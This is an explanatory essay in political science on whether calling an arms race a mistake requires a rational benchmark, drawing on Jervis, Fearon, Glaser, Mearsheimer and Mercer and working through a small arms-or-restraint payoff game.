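# Do explanations of arms races and technology races need a rational benchmark?

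## Races, security and the meanings of "rational"

An arms race is a competition in which two or more states enlarge or modernise their arsenals to shift the balance of power between them, or to keep a rival from shifting it. The political scientist George Downs defines the term roughly this way in his encyclopedia entry *Arms Race*. In a technology race, states or companies compete to be first with a powerful technology, or to stay ahead in it, whether or not it is a weapon.

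Observers of a race often agree on what happened but disagree on whether it made sense. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, American officials and scientists argued over a crash programme to develop the far more destructive hydrogen bomb before President Truman approved it. According to Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, opponents thought the American margin of safety was so large that the country would be in no danger even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Advocates answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

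Someone who thinks the advocates were right will call that decision prudent and explain it by the Soviet threat, while someone who thinks the opponents were right will call it folly and must also explain why officials chose it. Perhaps they panicked, misread Soviet intentions, or gave in to people who stood to gain from the programme. These explanations differ largely because the two observers began with different views of what a sensible government would have done.

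The demand for a special explanation of arms races is fairly recent. Downs dates the term "arms race" to the 1850s but finds that people began to see such races as a pathology only at the end of the First World War. Politicians and the public could not explain that war as the product of political or strategic calculation, and they adopted the idea that competition in arms had acquired a momentum of its own. From then on, people who asked why states had raced tended to assume that something had gone wrong.

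### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Most theories of arms races start from anarchy, which here means the absence of any authority above states, not chaos. Kydd's *International Relations Theory* explains the most important consequence for races: states have no court to enforce their agreements, as private parties do. They keep only the agreements they still want to keep or can enforce on each other by threats. A promise not to build a weapon is therefore only as reliable as the promiser's continuing interest in honouring it, and Jervis points out that even leaders who mean what they promise cannot bind their successors.

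Anarchy creates the security dilemma, a term that John Herz coined in 1950, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?*. Jervis's definition, now the standard one, is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. The British International Studies Association (BISA) illustrates the dilemma with two strangers, one of whom has a stick. The other cannot tell what the stick is for and picks up a bigger one. The first then has to guess what that one is for, and each may keep picking up bigger sticks.

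Much of what people do for their own safety does not make others less safe. Jervis gives the example of putting bars on the windows of a house, which need alarm only burglars. But Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also raid the coasts of other maritime states and cut off their trade. When the British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald explained his government's policy on naval disarmament to the Japanese between the wars, he assured them that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. Jervis comments that the problem was the effect of British policy on Japan, whatever Britain wanted.

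The severity of the dilemma depends on the conditions a state faces, or its security environment. The political scientist Charles Glaser, in an article for the university magazine GW Research (2011), names three elements of this environment. The first is relative power, meaning the resources a state can turn into military force compared with its rival's. The second is how easy attack is compared with defence. Oceans and nuclear weapons both favour the defender, so a weaker state protected by either can hold off a stronger one. The third is what the state knows about its rival's motives.

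Glaser uses a deliberately simple division of states by motive. A security-seeking state wants to be safe and keep what it has. A greedy state wants to change the status quo in its own favour, even if it feels entirely safe. The same build-up can be right against one and wrong against the other. During the Cold War, American "hawks" thought the Soviet Union was greedy and called for military strength to deter it. "Doves" thought it was largely insecure and arming in reaction to American policy, so they called for restraint to calm its fears. Each camp may have reasoned soundly from its own view of Soviet motives. In a later essay, *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) notes that the standard prescription against a greedy state is to deter it, and that an insecure state is harder to deal with because measures that would deter a greedy rival may frighten an insecure one into arming further.

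As Jervis presents it, the hydrogen bomb dispute was about how badly the United States would suffer if it held back and the Soviet Union did not. So two people can reach opposite verdicts on a build-up because they disagree about the rival's motives or about their own side's vulnerability. Even if they agree on both, they may differ over how much they would give up for a little more safety, which Jervis treats as a separate matter of taste.

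### What "rational" can mean

Calling a build-up irrational can mean several things, and much of the dispute over explaining races comes from running them together.

The complaint is often about means. People are instrumentally rational when they take effective means to their ends. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking and therefore stops buying cigarettes. Someone who kept buying them while still intending to quit would be irrational in this sense. A government is irrational in the same way if it wants to be safe but adopts a programme that it can see will make it less safe.

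A different complaint is that a state mishandles evidence. The course handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011) reproduces the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition of epistemic rationality as believing what one's evidence strongly supports and not believing what it makes improbable. A defence ministry that takes every ambiguous photograph to show a missile silo is irrational in this sense, even if it responds sensibly to the number of silos it believes exist.

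People also say "irrational" when they only mean that someone was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses a familiar example to show the difference. A woman who wants a gin and tonic mixes tonic with petrol from a bottle that she believes contains gin. Her choice fits her aim and her beliefs, but one of those beliefs is false. Whether she also reasoned badly depends on her evidence. Her belief would be reasonable if the bottle had a gin label, but not if it smelled of petrol. Similarly, a government may weigh the available intelligence carefully and still arm against a threat that does not exist. It can also reach the truth by luck, when a prejudiced minister happens to be right about the rival.

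A choice can be rational in the instrumental sense even if its goal is bad. The same encyclopedia entry describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. Pressing the button is a fully coherent choice. Some philosophers hold that what a person ought to do depends on what is truly valuable, and they would deny that he ought to press it, but they are judging his aim. Calling an arms build-up instrumentally rational is therefore not praise, since an aggressor who wants a neighbour's territory may arm very skilfully to get it.

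Some scholars of international politics build a restriction on goals into the word "rational". Mearsheimer and Rosato (2023), in *How States Think*, argue that most states are rational most of the time, even when their policies fail. In *What Makes a State Rational?*, a review of the book, Gluck (2023) explains that they require a state to put its own survival first. Their other requirements concern how the state makes decisions. Its leaders must rely on credible theories of how the world works, and its government must settle policy through open deliberation. Gluck cannot see how reasoning from credible theories differs from the usual picture, in which leaders estimate how likely various outcomes are and choose the option with the best prospects. He also finds the historical cases too thin to show that real deliberation took place. For explaining races, the useful point is that a test of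 the procedure and a test of the policy can give different results. A cabinet may debate freely and still choose a harmful build-up, or it may be bullied into a decision that happens to be right.

In this dispute, the rational benchmark is the policy that an actor, treated as a single decision-maker, would choose given its goals, its situation and the information available to it. The benchmark covers the choice of means and the use of evidence, but not luck. A government that armed because of credible but misleading intelligence has met it, even if a historian with access to the rival's archives can see that the arms were unnecessary. The benchmark takes the actor's goals as given, so anyone applying it has to say what those goals were.

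Those who treat a state as a single decision-maker admit that this is a fiction. Glaser says in GW Research that the assumption of a rational, unitary state "clearly is not accurate" but suits a theory about the outside pressures states face. Kydd thinks the assumption of rationality is false as a description, though perhaps close enough in some settings, and keeps it because it yields coherent theories. One dispute is over whether a false description can legitimately contribute to an explanation.

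### Bad races without bad choices

Two well-known games show how a race can leave every participant worse off even though none of them has chosen badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes the usual case of two accomplices held in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with the promise of early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Each does better to confess whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. In an arms race with the same structure, each state would rather be armed whether or not its rival is, so both arm and pay for weapons that give neither an advantage.

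The stag hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau, involves less conflict than the prisoner's dilemma. Hunters who all hold their positions will catch a stag and eat well, but if any one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. Jervis applies this to arms. Each state most prefers mutual disarmament, then being armed while its rival is not, then both being armed, and last being disarmed while its rival is armed. The prisoner's dilemma differs only in that the first two preferences are swapped. This matters because a state in a stag hunt has no reason to arm unless it doubts the other side. It may still have grounds for doubt, since the other side may not understand the situation, may lack self-control, or may have the same worries about its partners.

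So races in which both sides arm can look the same from outside but have quite different origins. Both sides may prefer an advantage to mutual restraint. Both may prefer restraint but have good reason to distrust each other. Or both may prefer restraint but distrust each other for no good reason. Somebody has made a mistake only in the last case.

A 1903 British army memorandum quoted by Jervis shows how hard it can be to tell them apart. W. G. Nicholson was weighing whether Britain should extend a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would roughly cancel out and both would have spent the money, but Britain would be better off than if only Russia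 had a line. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. Jervis observes that Nicholson never considered the possibility that neither side would build, and that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

Nicholson's list does not show whether Britain would rather have had the only railway or no railways at all, and the importance of the omission depends on that preference. If Britain preferred to have the only railway, building was its best choice whatever Russia did, and the omission hid only the chance of a bargain. If Britain preferred no railways, its best choice depended on what Russia was likely to do, and Nicholson had left out the outcome his government should have wanted most.

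The claim that nobody errs in a prisoner's dilemma holds when the players meet once, but states set military budgets year after year. Jervis points out that when the game goes on indefinitely, arming is no longer the only rational response, because each side can reward restraint and punish its absence. Kydd lists several reasons why states may still fail to cooperate. For example, each may know things about itself that the other does not, neither may be able to detect cheating quickly, and leaders may care too little about later years. A long race may be a sensible response to such obstacles or a failure to see a way round them, and we cannot tell which from the outcome alone.

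Theories of rational choice do not always give one answer either. Suppose a hunter has no idea what his partner will do. Under one rule described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he guards against the worst result, which in a stag hunt always means going after the small game. Under another rule, he treats his partner's two options as equally likely, which sometimes favours the stag. Gluck finds a similar split among students of foreign policy. On one realist view, a rational state must act on the mere possibility of conflict, but Gluck thinks it can and should weigh how probable conflict is. Two analysts who agree on every fact about a race could set different benchmarks for it solely because they use different standards of rationality.

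### Explaining a race as a failure

When scholars conclude that a state armed in a way that served it badly, they usually give one of two kinds of explanation.

A mistake explanation points to false beliefs, biased reasoning or poor judgement. Downs describes a group of theorists in the 1970s and 1980s who traced arms races to ordinary human psychology. They argued that leaders underestimate how far a rival's arming comes from fear or domestic politics, and put it down to aggression. Leaders also assume the rival understands that their own arming is defensive. Each side therefore thinks that only the other is becoming more hostile. Taliaferro, in *Security Seeking under Anarchy*, similarly says that states often expand because their leaders wrongly believe that only aggression can make them safe.

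A domestic-distortion explanation instead attributes a race to groups or institutions inside the state that pull policy away from what would serve the state as a whole. Jervis mentions that pressure from a military-industrial complex, meaning the armed services and the firms that supply them, makes cooperation especially hard even for states content with the status quo. Each person involved may be choosing shrewdly. The shipbuilder gets orders, the admiral gets ships and the legislator gets jobs for the district, but the fleet leaves the country less secure. This looks like an error only if we treat the country as a single actor and choose to judge the policy by the country's security rather than the shipbuilder's profit.

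Both kinds of explanation seem to depend on comparing what the state did with what it would have done if its leaders had judged well or the interest groups had been weaker. *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (Glaser 2004) makes the comparison explicit by separating build-ups that a state's security environment requires from those that fit it poorly. The political scientist Fearon also argues that such explanations need a benchmark, while critics such as Jonathan Mercer deny that psychological explanations need one first.

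Suppose a historian shows that a cabinet ordered more missiles because it overestimated its rival's hostility. She can show how the fear led to the order without any view on how many missiles the country needed, but she needs such a view to call the order a blunder. The dispute is over whether she also needs one to explain why the race took place.

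## The argument that calling a race a mistake presupposes a benchmark

A historian who calls the missile order a blunder must believe that the cabinet could have done something better, and the case for a benchmark starts there.

1. A build-up is a mistake only if it served the state's goals worse than another policy open to the state at the time.
2. To name that better policy, one has to say what the state's goals were, what options it had and what information was available to it.
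3. Goals, options and information together determine what a well-judging state would have done, which is the rational benchmark.
4. To blame error or domestic politics for a race is to explain why the state departed from the benchmark.
5. Anyone who offers such an explanation must therefore first say where the benchmark lies.

The argument's conclusion is a little stronger than its opening premise supports, because showing that a decision was a mistake requires only one better alternative. If a cabinet ordered sixty missiles and fifty would plainly have served it better, it made a mistake, even if nobody can tell whether forty would have been better still. A historian needs the whole benchmark to say how large the error was, or how much of the build-up it accounts for.

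The analyst also has to decide whose options count. Suppose a prime minister wanted to hold back, but the legislature would have removed him from office for it. The country could have chosen restraint, but arguably he could not. An analyst who treats the state as a single decision-maker ignores the legislature when setting the benchmark, and then counts its influence as a domestic distortion. An analyst who treats the legislature as one of the prime minister's constraints will find that he did the best he could. The facts are the same in both accounts, so the analyst has to choose one and say which.

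Information matters because, as with the petrol mistaken for gin, a bad result does not prove bad judgement. In *Reckless States and Realism*, Mearsheimer (2009) distinguishes rational states that miscalculate from states that behave foolishly. Rational states sometimes guess wrong because adversaries hide their aims and strength, and nobody knows beforehand how an army will fight. Foolish states ignore relevant information or attend to things that hardly matter. An analyst can tell whether a disastrous build-up was a miscalculation or foolish only after establishing what the government could have known.

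### Fearon's two pairs of definitions

James Fearon made the argument precise in a 1998 article, *Domestic Politics, Foreign Policy, and Theories of International Relations*. Scholars often contrast domestic explanations of foreign policy with "systemic" ones, which appeal to a state's position among other states. Fearon offered two pairs of definitions to clarify this contrast.

In the first pair, a systemic theory (S1) treats states as unitary, rational actors that choose their actions by considering what other states will do. A domestic explanation (D1) is one in which politics inside at least one state leads to a foreign policy that is suboptimal by some normative standard. In the second pair, a systemic theory (S2) must also avoid explaining behaviour by any characteristic of particular states except their relative power. The domestic category (D2) includes everything under D1, plus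 explanations that rely on differences in states' institutions, cultures, economies or leaders' goals.

A government might arm heavily because the ruling party wants to recover a lost province, and buy exactly the forces it needs to do so. This explanation is domestic under the second pair of definitions, because the party's goal accounts for the buildup, but not under the first, because the state has acted as a rational unit with that goal would.

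The benchmark argument applies most directly to D1. "Suboptimal" has no meaning there until someone has worked out what a unitary, rational state would have done, which requires a theory of the S1 kind. Fearon concludes that domestic and systemic theories depend on each other. Systemic theories' dependence on domestic ones is easiest to see in their assumptions about states' goals. Glaser (2003), himself a structural realist, acknowledges in *Structural Realism in a more complex world* that structural realism, the family of theories that explain what states do by anarchy and the distribution of power, takes states' motives as given. He says that a more complete theory would include a layer explaining them. A systemic theorist cannot work out what a rational state would do without some account of what that state wants, and this will often be an account of its domestic politics.

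Fearon (1995) had already argued, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, that scholars must spell out what a rationalist explanation is before they can test it against its rivals. He divides explanations of war into three kinds. In the first, leaders are irrational. In the second, leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. In the third, rational leaders consider the losses and fight anyway.

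War is costly, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war eventually produced. A rationalist explanation therefore has to show what stopped them from finding a bargain. Saying that anarchy permits war, or that each side expected to gain from it, is not enough. Fearon finds two obstacles convincing. Leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve and reason to misrepresent it, and some bargains would collapse because one side would later have an incentive to break them. He also considers disputes over something indivisible, but thinks most issues between states allow side-payments or other compromises.

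Fearon writes about war, and he allows that anarchy and the security dilemma may well foster arms races. But arms races, like wars, are costly. Two rivals who end with the balance of forces they began with would both have preferred to keep that balance while spending less. An analyst who says that any sensible state would have armed in that position still has to explain why the rivals could not agree to hold back. Otherwise the analyst may be using too lenient a standard and mistaking a real error for prudence.

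### Glaser's rational and suboptimal races

Glaser applied this reasoning to arms races in his 2004 article. According to Thomas Pankratz's summary for the Austrian Ministry of Defence, Glaser found two camps in earlier research. One drew on the security dilemma and held that races reduce security, while the other held that arms increase security by strengthening deterrence. Glaser objected that nobody had clearly separated a state's interests and circumstances from the effects of its arming.

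Glaser therefore asks whether a build-up was the state's best way to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. If a state's environment requires a build-up, the state should go ahead even though this might provoke a war. A build-up that does not suit the state's environment makes war unnecessarily likely.

This affects what we can infer from races often preceding wars. A dangerous environment may cause both the race and the war, so a state that held back might have faced the war anyway and lost. Pankratz points out the corollary that a state can also err by failing to arm when conditions call for it. Glaser's standard therefore does not automatically favour restraint, although he judges nearly all the cases he examines to be suboptimal.

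Glaser (2010) sets out the theory behind the standard at length in *Rational Theory of International Politics*. In this theory, a state's best strategy depends on its motives as well as its security environment, so a greedy state and a security-seeking state in the same position can have different benchmarks. In a critical review, *Realists as Idealists*, Mearsheimer (2011) quotes Glaser as saying that the book concerns the strategies "a state should choose", and that this is essentially the same as assuming that the state is rational. Historians can therefore use the same calculation that would guide a government's choice to work out what a rational government would have done.

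A later chapter applies Glaser's theory to arms races and tests it with counterfactuals. The theory prescribes behaviour rather than predicts it, so a state that raced unwisely does not count against it. The test is whether the state would have done better by following the prescription. He reports in GW Research that in three large races the states had better alternatives. But nobody can observe how an alternative would have turned out, and a policy that was right on the evidence may turn out badly. A fair comparison therefore uses what each policy could be expected to achieve at the time, which again requires reconstructing what the government knew.

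Mearsheimer calls what the book provides a "rational baseline". Glaser himself makes the link to error in the 2003 essay, where he argues that when states pursue suboptimal policies, realism remains valuable but needs a companion theory to explain the suboptimal behaviour. His example is a state that misperceives its surroundings. Structural realism can explain how the state acts given its mistaken perceptions, but another theory has to explain the misperceptions. The rational theory then both provides a benchmark and explains why a cabinet that thought its rival hostile ordered missiles, while psychology explains why the cabinet thought so.

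Several scholars have combined the two kinds of theory in this way. In Mearsheimer's account, Barry Posen holds that states follow realist logic when others seriously threaten them, but that in calmer times the habits of military organisations dominate policy and make it worse. Jack Snyder holds that selfish interest groups can usually sell bad ideas in "cartelized" political systems, where powerful groups trade support with one another, but have trouble doing so in democracies.

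A combination of this sort can become impossible to refute if the scholar attributes every build-up that looks prudent to the environment and every one that looks foolish to the admirals. Scholars can reduce this risk by fixing the benchmark from the state's circumstances before looking at what it built, and by saying in advance, as Posen and Snyder do, when distortions should appear.

### A worked example

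A small game shows how much the benchmark matters. A state and its rival each choose whether to arm or show restraint, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers are invented and measure how good each result is for the state.

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State arms | 3 | 2 |

The preferences are ordered as in a stag hunt. Let *p* be the probability that the rival shows restraint. The state's expected payoff from restraint is 4*p*, since it gets 4 if the rival also shows restraint and nothing otherwise. Its expected payoff from arming is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* > 2/3.

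Suppose the evidence available to the state puts *p* at 0.5. Arming is worth 2.5 and restraint 2.0, so a rational state arms. If the rival is in the same position, it arms too, and each gets 2 when both could have had 4. Neither state chose badly, so to explain this collectively bad outcome, an analyst should look at why each had such weak grounds for trusting the other.

Now suppose that *p* is 0.8 on the evidence. Arming is worth 2.8 and restraint 3.2, so the build-up is suboptimal, and the analyst has to explain why the cabinet didn't choose restraint. Perhaps it misread good evidence and acted as though *p* were 0.5, or it judged the rival correctly but gave in to the shipbuilders.

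Finally, if the payoff for arming alone rises from 3 to 5, arming is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which exceeds 4*p* for every possible probability. The state does better to arm whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither evidence about the rival's intentions nor a bias in reading it would then affect the decision. An explanation should start from the state's desire for an advantage, or from the lack of any way to make a promise of restraint binding.

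In all three versions, an outside observer sees a state building weapons against a rival. Documents proving that its leaders were biased would not settle which version applies. Suppose the evidence supports 0.5 and a fearful cabinet believes 0.3. The cabinet has misjudged the evidence, but arming would still be the better choice at 0.5, by 2.5 to 2.0. Fear may well have moved the ministers to arm, but it does not explain a departure from what a clear-headed government would have done, because such a government would also have armed.

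Each of Fearon's two obstacles to a bargain appears in one version of the game. With the original payoffs, both states want mutual restraint, but a rival learns little from a promise of restraint alone. A state that secretly intends to arm would make the same promise as an honest one, because it gets 3 if its rival shows restraint and 2 if its rival arms. With the payoff of 5, a state would break the agreement even if it expected the other side to keep it.

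Information about motives affects the choice in the same way. Suppose the state does not know whether its rival has the original payoffs or is a greedier type that gets 5 for arming alone. The greedier type always arms, so *p* cannot be higher than the chance that the rival has the original payoffs. If the chance of facing the greedier type is more than one in three, *p* is below 2/3 and arming is the better policy, even if a rival with the original payoffs would be certain not to arm.

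Assuming that both sides are rational does not determine *p*. With the original payoffs, two states will both restrain if they confidently expect restraint from each other and both arm if they confidently expect arms, and either expectation will turn out to be correct. To set the benchmark for a real race, a historian therefore has to find out what the parties had reason to expect of each other.

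### How much the argument establishes

The claim that explaining races requires a rational benchmark may be about words, about measurement or about how states behave, and these versions differ greatly in strength.

The claim about words is that calling a policy a "mistake" implies a standard that the policy failed to meet. This is nearly true by definition, so it is hard to reject. It also commits people to very little, since the historian of the missile order can accept it and avoid the word.

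The claim about measurement is that, without a baseline, nobody can say how much difference domestic politics made. If a state built sixty ships partly because shipbuilders pressed for them, their pressure may not account for all sixty. To work out how many ships it added, one has to know how many the state would have built without it.

But that baseline need not be the rational one. Suppose a rational state would have built forty ships, and this government built sixty. Without the shipbuilders' influence, it would still have built fifty, because its admirals overrated the rival. The total excess over the rational benchmark is twenty ships, but the shipbuilders account for only ten. To isolate one influence, an analyst removes it and leaves the other imperfections in place. A comparison with similar states that had weaker shipbuilders, or with the same state at an earlier date, might provide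 such an estimate without any theory of ideal policy. The analyst needs the rational benchmark to measure the total excess, but only sometimes to measure the effect of a single cause.

The claim about behaviour is that real states mostly do what the benchmark prescribes. This is an empirical generalisation, and the fact that calling a race a mistake presupposes a benchmark does not support it. A teacher needs a dictionary to count spelling mistakes, but owning one does not show that the pupils spell well. According to Mearsheimer, Kenneth Waltz's theory contains a baseline for rational conduct, although Waltz believes that states often ignore it.

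Theorists who want to explain behaviour by assuming rationality do need the empirical claim. Mearsheimer says that for them misguided policies must be the exception, though he concedes that nobody can say precisely how many exceptions are too many. Glaser's judgements of past races do not support the claim, since he found few of the build-ups rational. But they do not refute it either, because famous races are a poor sample of state behaviour. The sample leaves out governments that prudently declined to start a race.

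The practical difference between the claims is the burden of proof. If states nearly always followed the benchmark, an analyst could presume that a given build-up was sensible until someone showed otherwise. The claims about words and measurement don't justify that presumption. They require the analyst to work out what a rational state would have done, but leave open whether this one did it.

### Whose goals set the standard

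Fearon's D1 definition refers to "some normative standard", and he recognises that choosing one is a problem. A person can have goals, but a country contains many people who want different things, and it may not have a consistent set of preferences on which to base a benchmark.

Suppose three groups are deciding on a fleet. The navy's supporters prefer a large fleet to a small one, and a small one to none. The treasury prefers a small fleet, then none, then a large one. A peace party prefers no fleet, but ranks a large fleet above a small one because it thinks a small one would provoke the rival without being able to face it. Two of the three groups therefore prefer a large fleet to a small one, two prefer a small fleet to none, and two prefer none to a large one. The majority's preferences are circular, so whatever the government builds, most of the groups would rather have had something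 else.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. His theorem covers rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a single consistent ranking for the group. No such rule can handle every possible set of individual rankings, respect any preference that everyone shares, compare two options solely by how people rank those two, and also avoid letting one person dictate the result. An analyst therefore cannot always derive what a country wanted from what its people wanted.

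There are three ways around this problem, and each has a drawback. The first is to stipulate a goal, usually security. Glaser does roughly this in GW Research when he imagines a state with a well-defined national interest. The choice of goal is explicit, but the verdict holds only for that goal. A government that wanted prestige or territory may have done very well by its own standards.

Alternatively, the analyst can use the preferences of a real person, such as the head of government or the median voter, the one with as many voters on one side as on the other. If the head of government's preferences are the standard, a ruler who enriches his friends with naval contracts makes no mistake, and the analyst misses the domestic distortion. The median voter is a reliable guide only when the options can be placed on a scale so that each voter likes them less as they move away from that voter's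 favorite in either direction. The fleet example doesn't meet this condition because the peace party prefers both extremes to the middle.

The remaining way is to condemn a policy only if some alternative would have been better for every group in the country. This avoids weighing one group's interests against another's, but very few build-ups will fail the test. The shipbuilders would have lost their orders under a policy of restraint, so building the fleet passes the test unless the other groups could have compensated them and still been better off.

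A benchmark is still possible, but the claim that a race was a mistake is incomplete until the speaker specifies what the state is assumed to have wanted. Stipulating security as the goal is reasonable for most of the races that people argue about, because the governments themselves defended their programmes as necessary for security. It is less suitable when the leaders plainly had another aim.

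### Domestic causes without error

The benchmark argument also does not apply to many domestic explanations, because they do not depend on anyone having made a mistake. Fearon notes that when leaders gain from a war whose burdens fall on the population, the war may be rational for them. He considers such explanations very important empirically, but sets them aside to study unitary states.

The worked example can represent a case like this. Suppose the evidence supports a *p* of 0.8, so that restraint is worth 3.2 to the country and arming 2.8. Suppose also that the cabinet cares about the country's payoff but gains an extra half point from the contracts if it arms. Arming is then worth 3.3 to the cabinet, more than the 3.2 from restraint, so it arms without anyone having misjudged anything. A historian can explain the decision completely by citing the cabinet's incentives, and needs the country's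 benchmark only to add that the decision was worse for the country.

In other cases, a domestic cause produces no loss. In Mearsheimer's example, nationalism did much to push Bismarck into three wars between 1864 and 1870. Nationalism is clearly a domestic cause, but Mearsheimer thinks the wars made good strategic sense because the Germany that emerged was more powerful than the Prussia it replaced. Fearon's wider definition, D2, would count this as a domestic explanation, but D1 would not. To test the explanation, one would ask what a Prussian government without nationalist aims would have done in the same position. This test compares two possible governments, both of which could be rational.

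The fourth step of the argument says that to blame domestic politics is to explain a departure from the benchmark. So this step is true only of D1 explanations. Someone who says "the navy lobby caused the race" may mean that the lobby led the country to act against its interests, or only that the lobby's wishes help to explain what happened. Only the first reading needs a rational benchmark.

### Mearsheimer's objections

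Mearsheimer, who is also a realist, attacks Glaser's book. Glaser is a "defensive" realist, who thinks the international system usually rewards restraint, while Mearsheimer thinks it often rewards the pursuit of power. In his review, Mearsheimer sets aside their disagreements about the offence-defence balance and about whether states can signal their intentions, and takes Glaser's theory as given.

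Mearsheimer first objects that Glaser's theory is normative and explains little. Great powers have often behaved recklessly by Glaser's standard, so the theory mainly describes how they ought to behave. For it to be useful, policy makers would have to change their thinking radically, and Glaser does not explain how that could happen. Mearsheimer contrasts him with Snyder, who can at least say that policy should improve as democracy spreads.

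This criticism of Glaser's hopes for influence has force, but it is much weaker against the use of his theory as a benchmark. Explaining why states frequently fall short of a standard requires having that standard. Glaser also does not accept that the theory only prescribes. In GW Research he says that it is also meant to help explain the past, and he applies it to the end of the Cold War and to Hitler's bid for continental dominance. He had already answered the general charge in his 2003 essay by treating a theory of good strategy and a theory of bad strategy as parts of one explanation. He still needs a reliable way to tell which of the two theories a given case requires.

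Mearsheimer's other objection is that the first state to take Glaser's advice would live among states that, by Glaser's own account, are prone to recklessness. He quotes the book as prescribing strategies for a state "facing a rational adversary", and replies that a first mover cannot assume its adversary is rational. Reckless states are harder to deter, since they may start wars that a rational state would avoid. Allies may arrive late or behave foolishly. Even a successful defensive coalition may first have to fight a ruinous war. The prudent course may therefore be to become much stronger than everyone else, and even consider preventive war against a rising power that might one day turn reckless. Mearsheimer admits that this could frighten the reckless states into behaving worse, but thinks some first movers would take the risk.

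The objection works against any benchmark that assumes sensible rivals, but not against having a benchmark at all. If the rational policy depends on the state's situation, a rival's likely folly is part of that situation. In the worked example, a reckless rival is one that may arm without good reason. If that possibility lowers *p* from 0.8 to 0.5, arming becomes the better choice, as Mearsheimer would expect. An analyst therefore has to judge each side of a race separately, since one state may start a race by mistake and the other may be right to join it.

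Mearsheimer remarks in a footnote that where defensive realists see states acting recklessly, he often sees them calculating strategically, and sometimes miscalculating. Both sides accept that states can depart from a rational standard, and they interpret many of the same events. They disagree about how often great powers have departed from it because they disagree about what behavior the international system rewards. If Mearsheimer is right about a given case, a theory like Snyder's explains a departure from rational conduct that did not occur.

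Departures are even rarer under the test of credible theories in his later book with Rosato. According to Lawfare's review, a theory's credibility depends on realistic assumptions, consistent logic and supporting evidence. The review adds that the two accept realist, liberal and constructivist theories as credible (constructivists emphasise shared ideas and identities). One minister who arms on realist grounds and another who holds back on liberal grounds could then both be rational in the same situation, so a historian cannot use this standard to determine how many ships were too many.

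## Explanations that claim to do without a benchmark

Some scholars think a historian can explain why a government built its ships without asking how many would have been enough. Mercer's *Rationality and Psychology in International Politics* (2005) attacks the demand for a benchmark most directly. He thinks other political scientists wrongly believe that biases and emotions cause only mistakes. He finds this belief among both rational-choice theorists, who explain what people do by the goals they pursue, and the political psychologists who criticise them.

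Mercer derives three "myths" from the belief that psychology explains only mistakes: that rationality is free of psychology, that psychological explanations need a rational baseline, and that psychology cannot explain accurate judgements. The myths support one another. If feelings and habits of mind only led people astray, a rational person would have neither. Analysts would first have to work out what such a person would do, and psychology would have nothing to explain when people got things right. Mercer grants that this view is consistent but thinks it is wrong on every point.

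### Psychology inside the baseline

Mercer compares rational-choice theory with behaviourism to argue that rationality depends on psychology. For about thirty years, behaviourists tried to explain behaviour by outside stimuli, without reference to the mind. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that nobody can tell what counts as a stimulus before seeing what the animal responds to. Mercer thinks the incentives in rational-choice theory have the same problem. Adults, children and pigeons respond differently to a chance to drink scotch, watch cartoons or eat a corn pellet, so whether something is an incentive depends on what the individual wants and believes.

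The same is true of threats and promises. Whether one government should threaten another depends on what the second will infer from the threat, which depends on how the second sees the first. In the game where two states choose between arming and restraint, the better policy depends on *p*, the probability that the rival shows restraint. A state can hardly estimate *p* without some idea of how the rival's leaders think. So Mercer is right that a benchmark for an arms race will contain psychology. This is consistent with the argument for a benchmark, which only requires an analyst to say what the better policy was.

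Mercer traces the dispute to two approaches to rationality. On the coherence approach, which economists favour, a judgement is rational if it contains no contradictions and follows the rules of logic and probability. The correspondence approach, which psychologists favour, assesses judgements by how well they fit the world, however people reach them. A minister who distrusts a rival state because he dislikes its ambassador reasons badly by the coherence standard, but he does well by the correspondence standard if such dislikes are usually good guides.

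A coherence baseline works best where a problem has one right answer. If you toss a coin six times, the sequence heads, tails, heads, tails, heads, tails has the same 1 in 64 chance as three heads followed by three tails, but many people think the alternating sequence is more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman designed experiments around problems of this kind. They used probability theory to find the right answer and psychology to explain why most people missed it.

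Questions in foreign policy seldom have such answers. Mercer asks whether President George W. Bush was mistaken in the spring of 2003 to see Saddam Hussein as an imminent threat. If Bush was right, there is no false belief for a bias to explain, although he may have been right for bad reasons. If he was wrong, a bias might explain the error, unless he knew the truth and lied. Even when scholars agree that a leader was wrong, they can choose from many possible causes, including wishful thinking, bad historical analogies, group pressure and a miserable childhood.

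This is a good reason to distrust many judgments of irrationality, but it does not show that psychologists can explain mistakes without a baseline. Nobody can explain Bush's mistake unless someone can establish that he made one, though a psychologist could still explain why he believed what he did.

### Reputation, trust and accuracy

Mercer's main example of a misleading baseline is reputation. Rational-choice theorists advise leaders that others will judge their resolve by their past conduct, so a reputation for firmness is worth defending. Mercer thinks reputations for resolve rarely form. Observers sometimes attribute a state's conduct to its character and sometimes to its circumstances. Past conduct is also an uncertain guide, because people behave consistently only across situations they themselves see as similar. He cites four studies, one of them his own, in which the rational models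 failed empirical tests, and concludes that rational actors should not fight wars over reputation. The same reasoning would count against building weapons mainly to look resolute.

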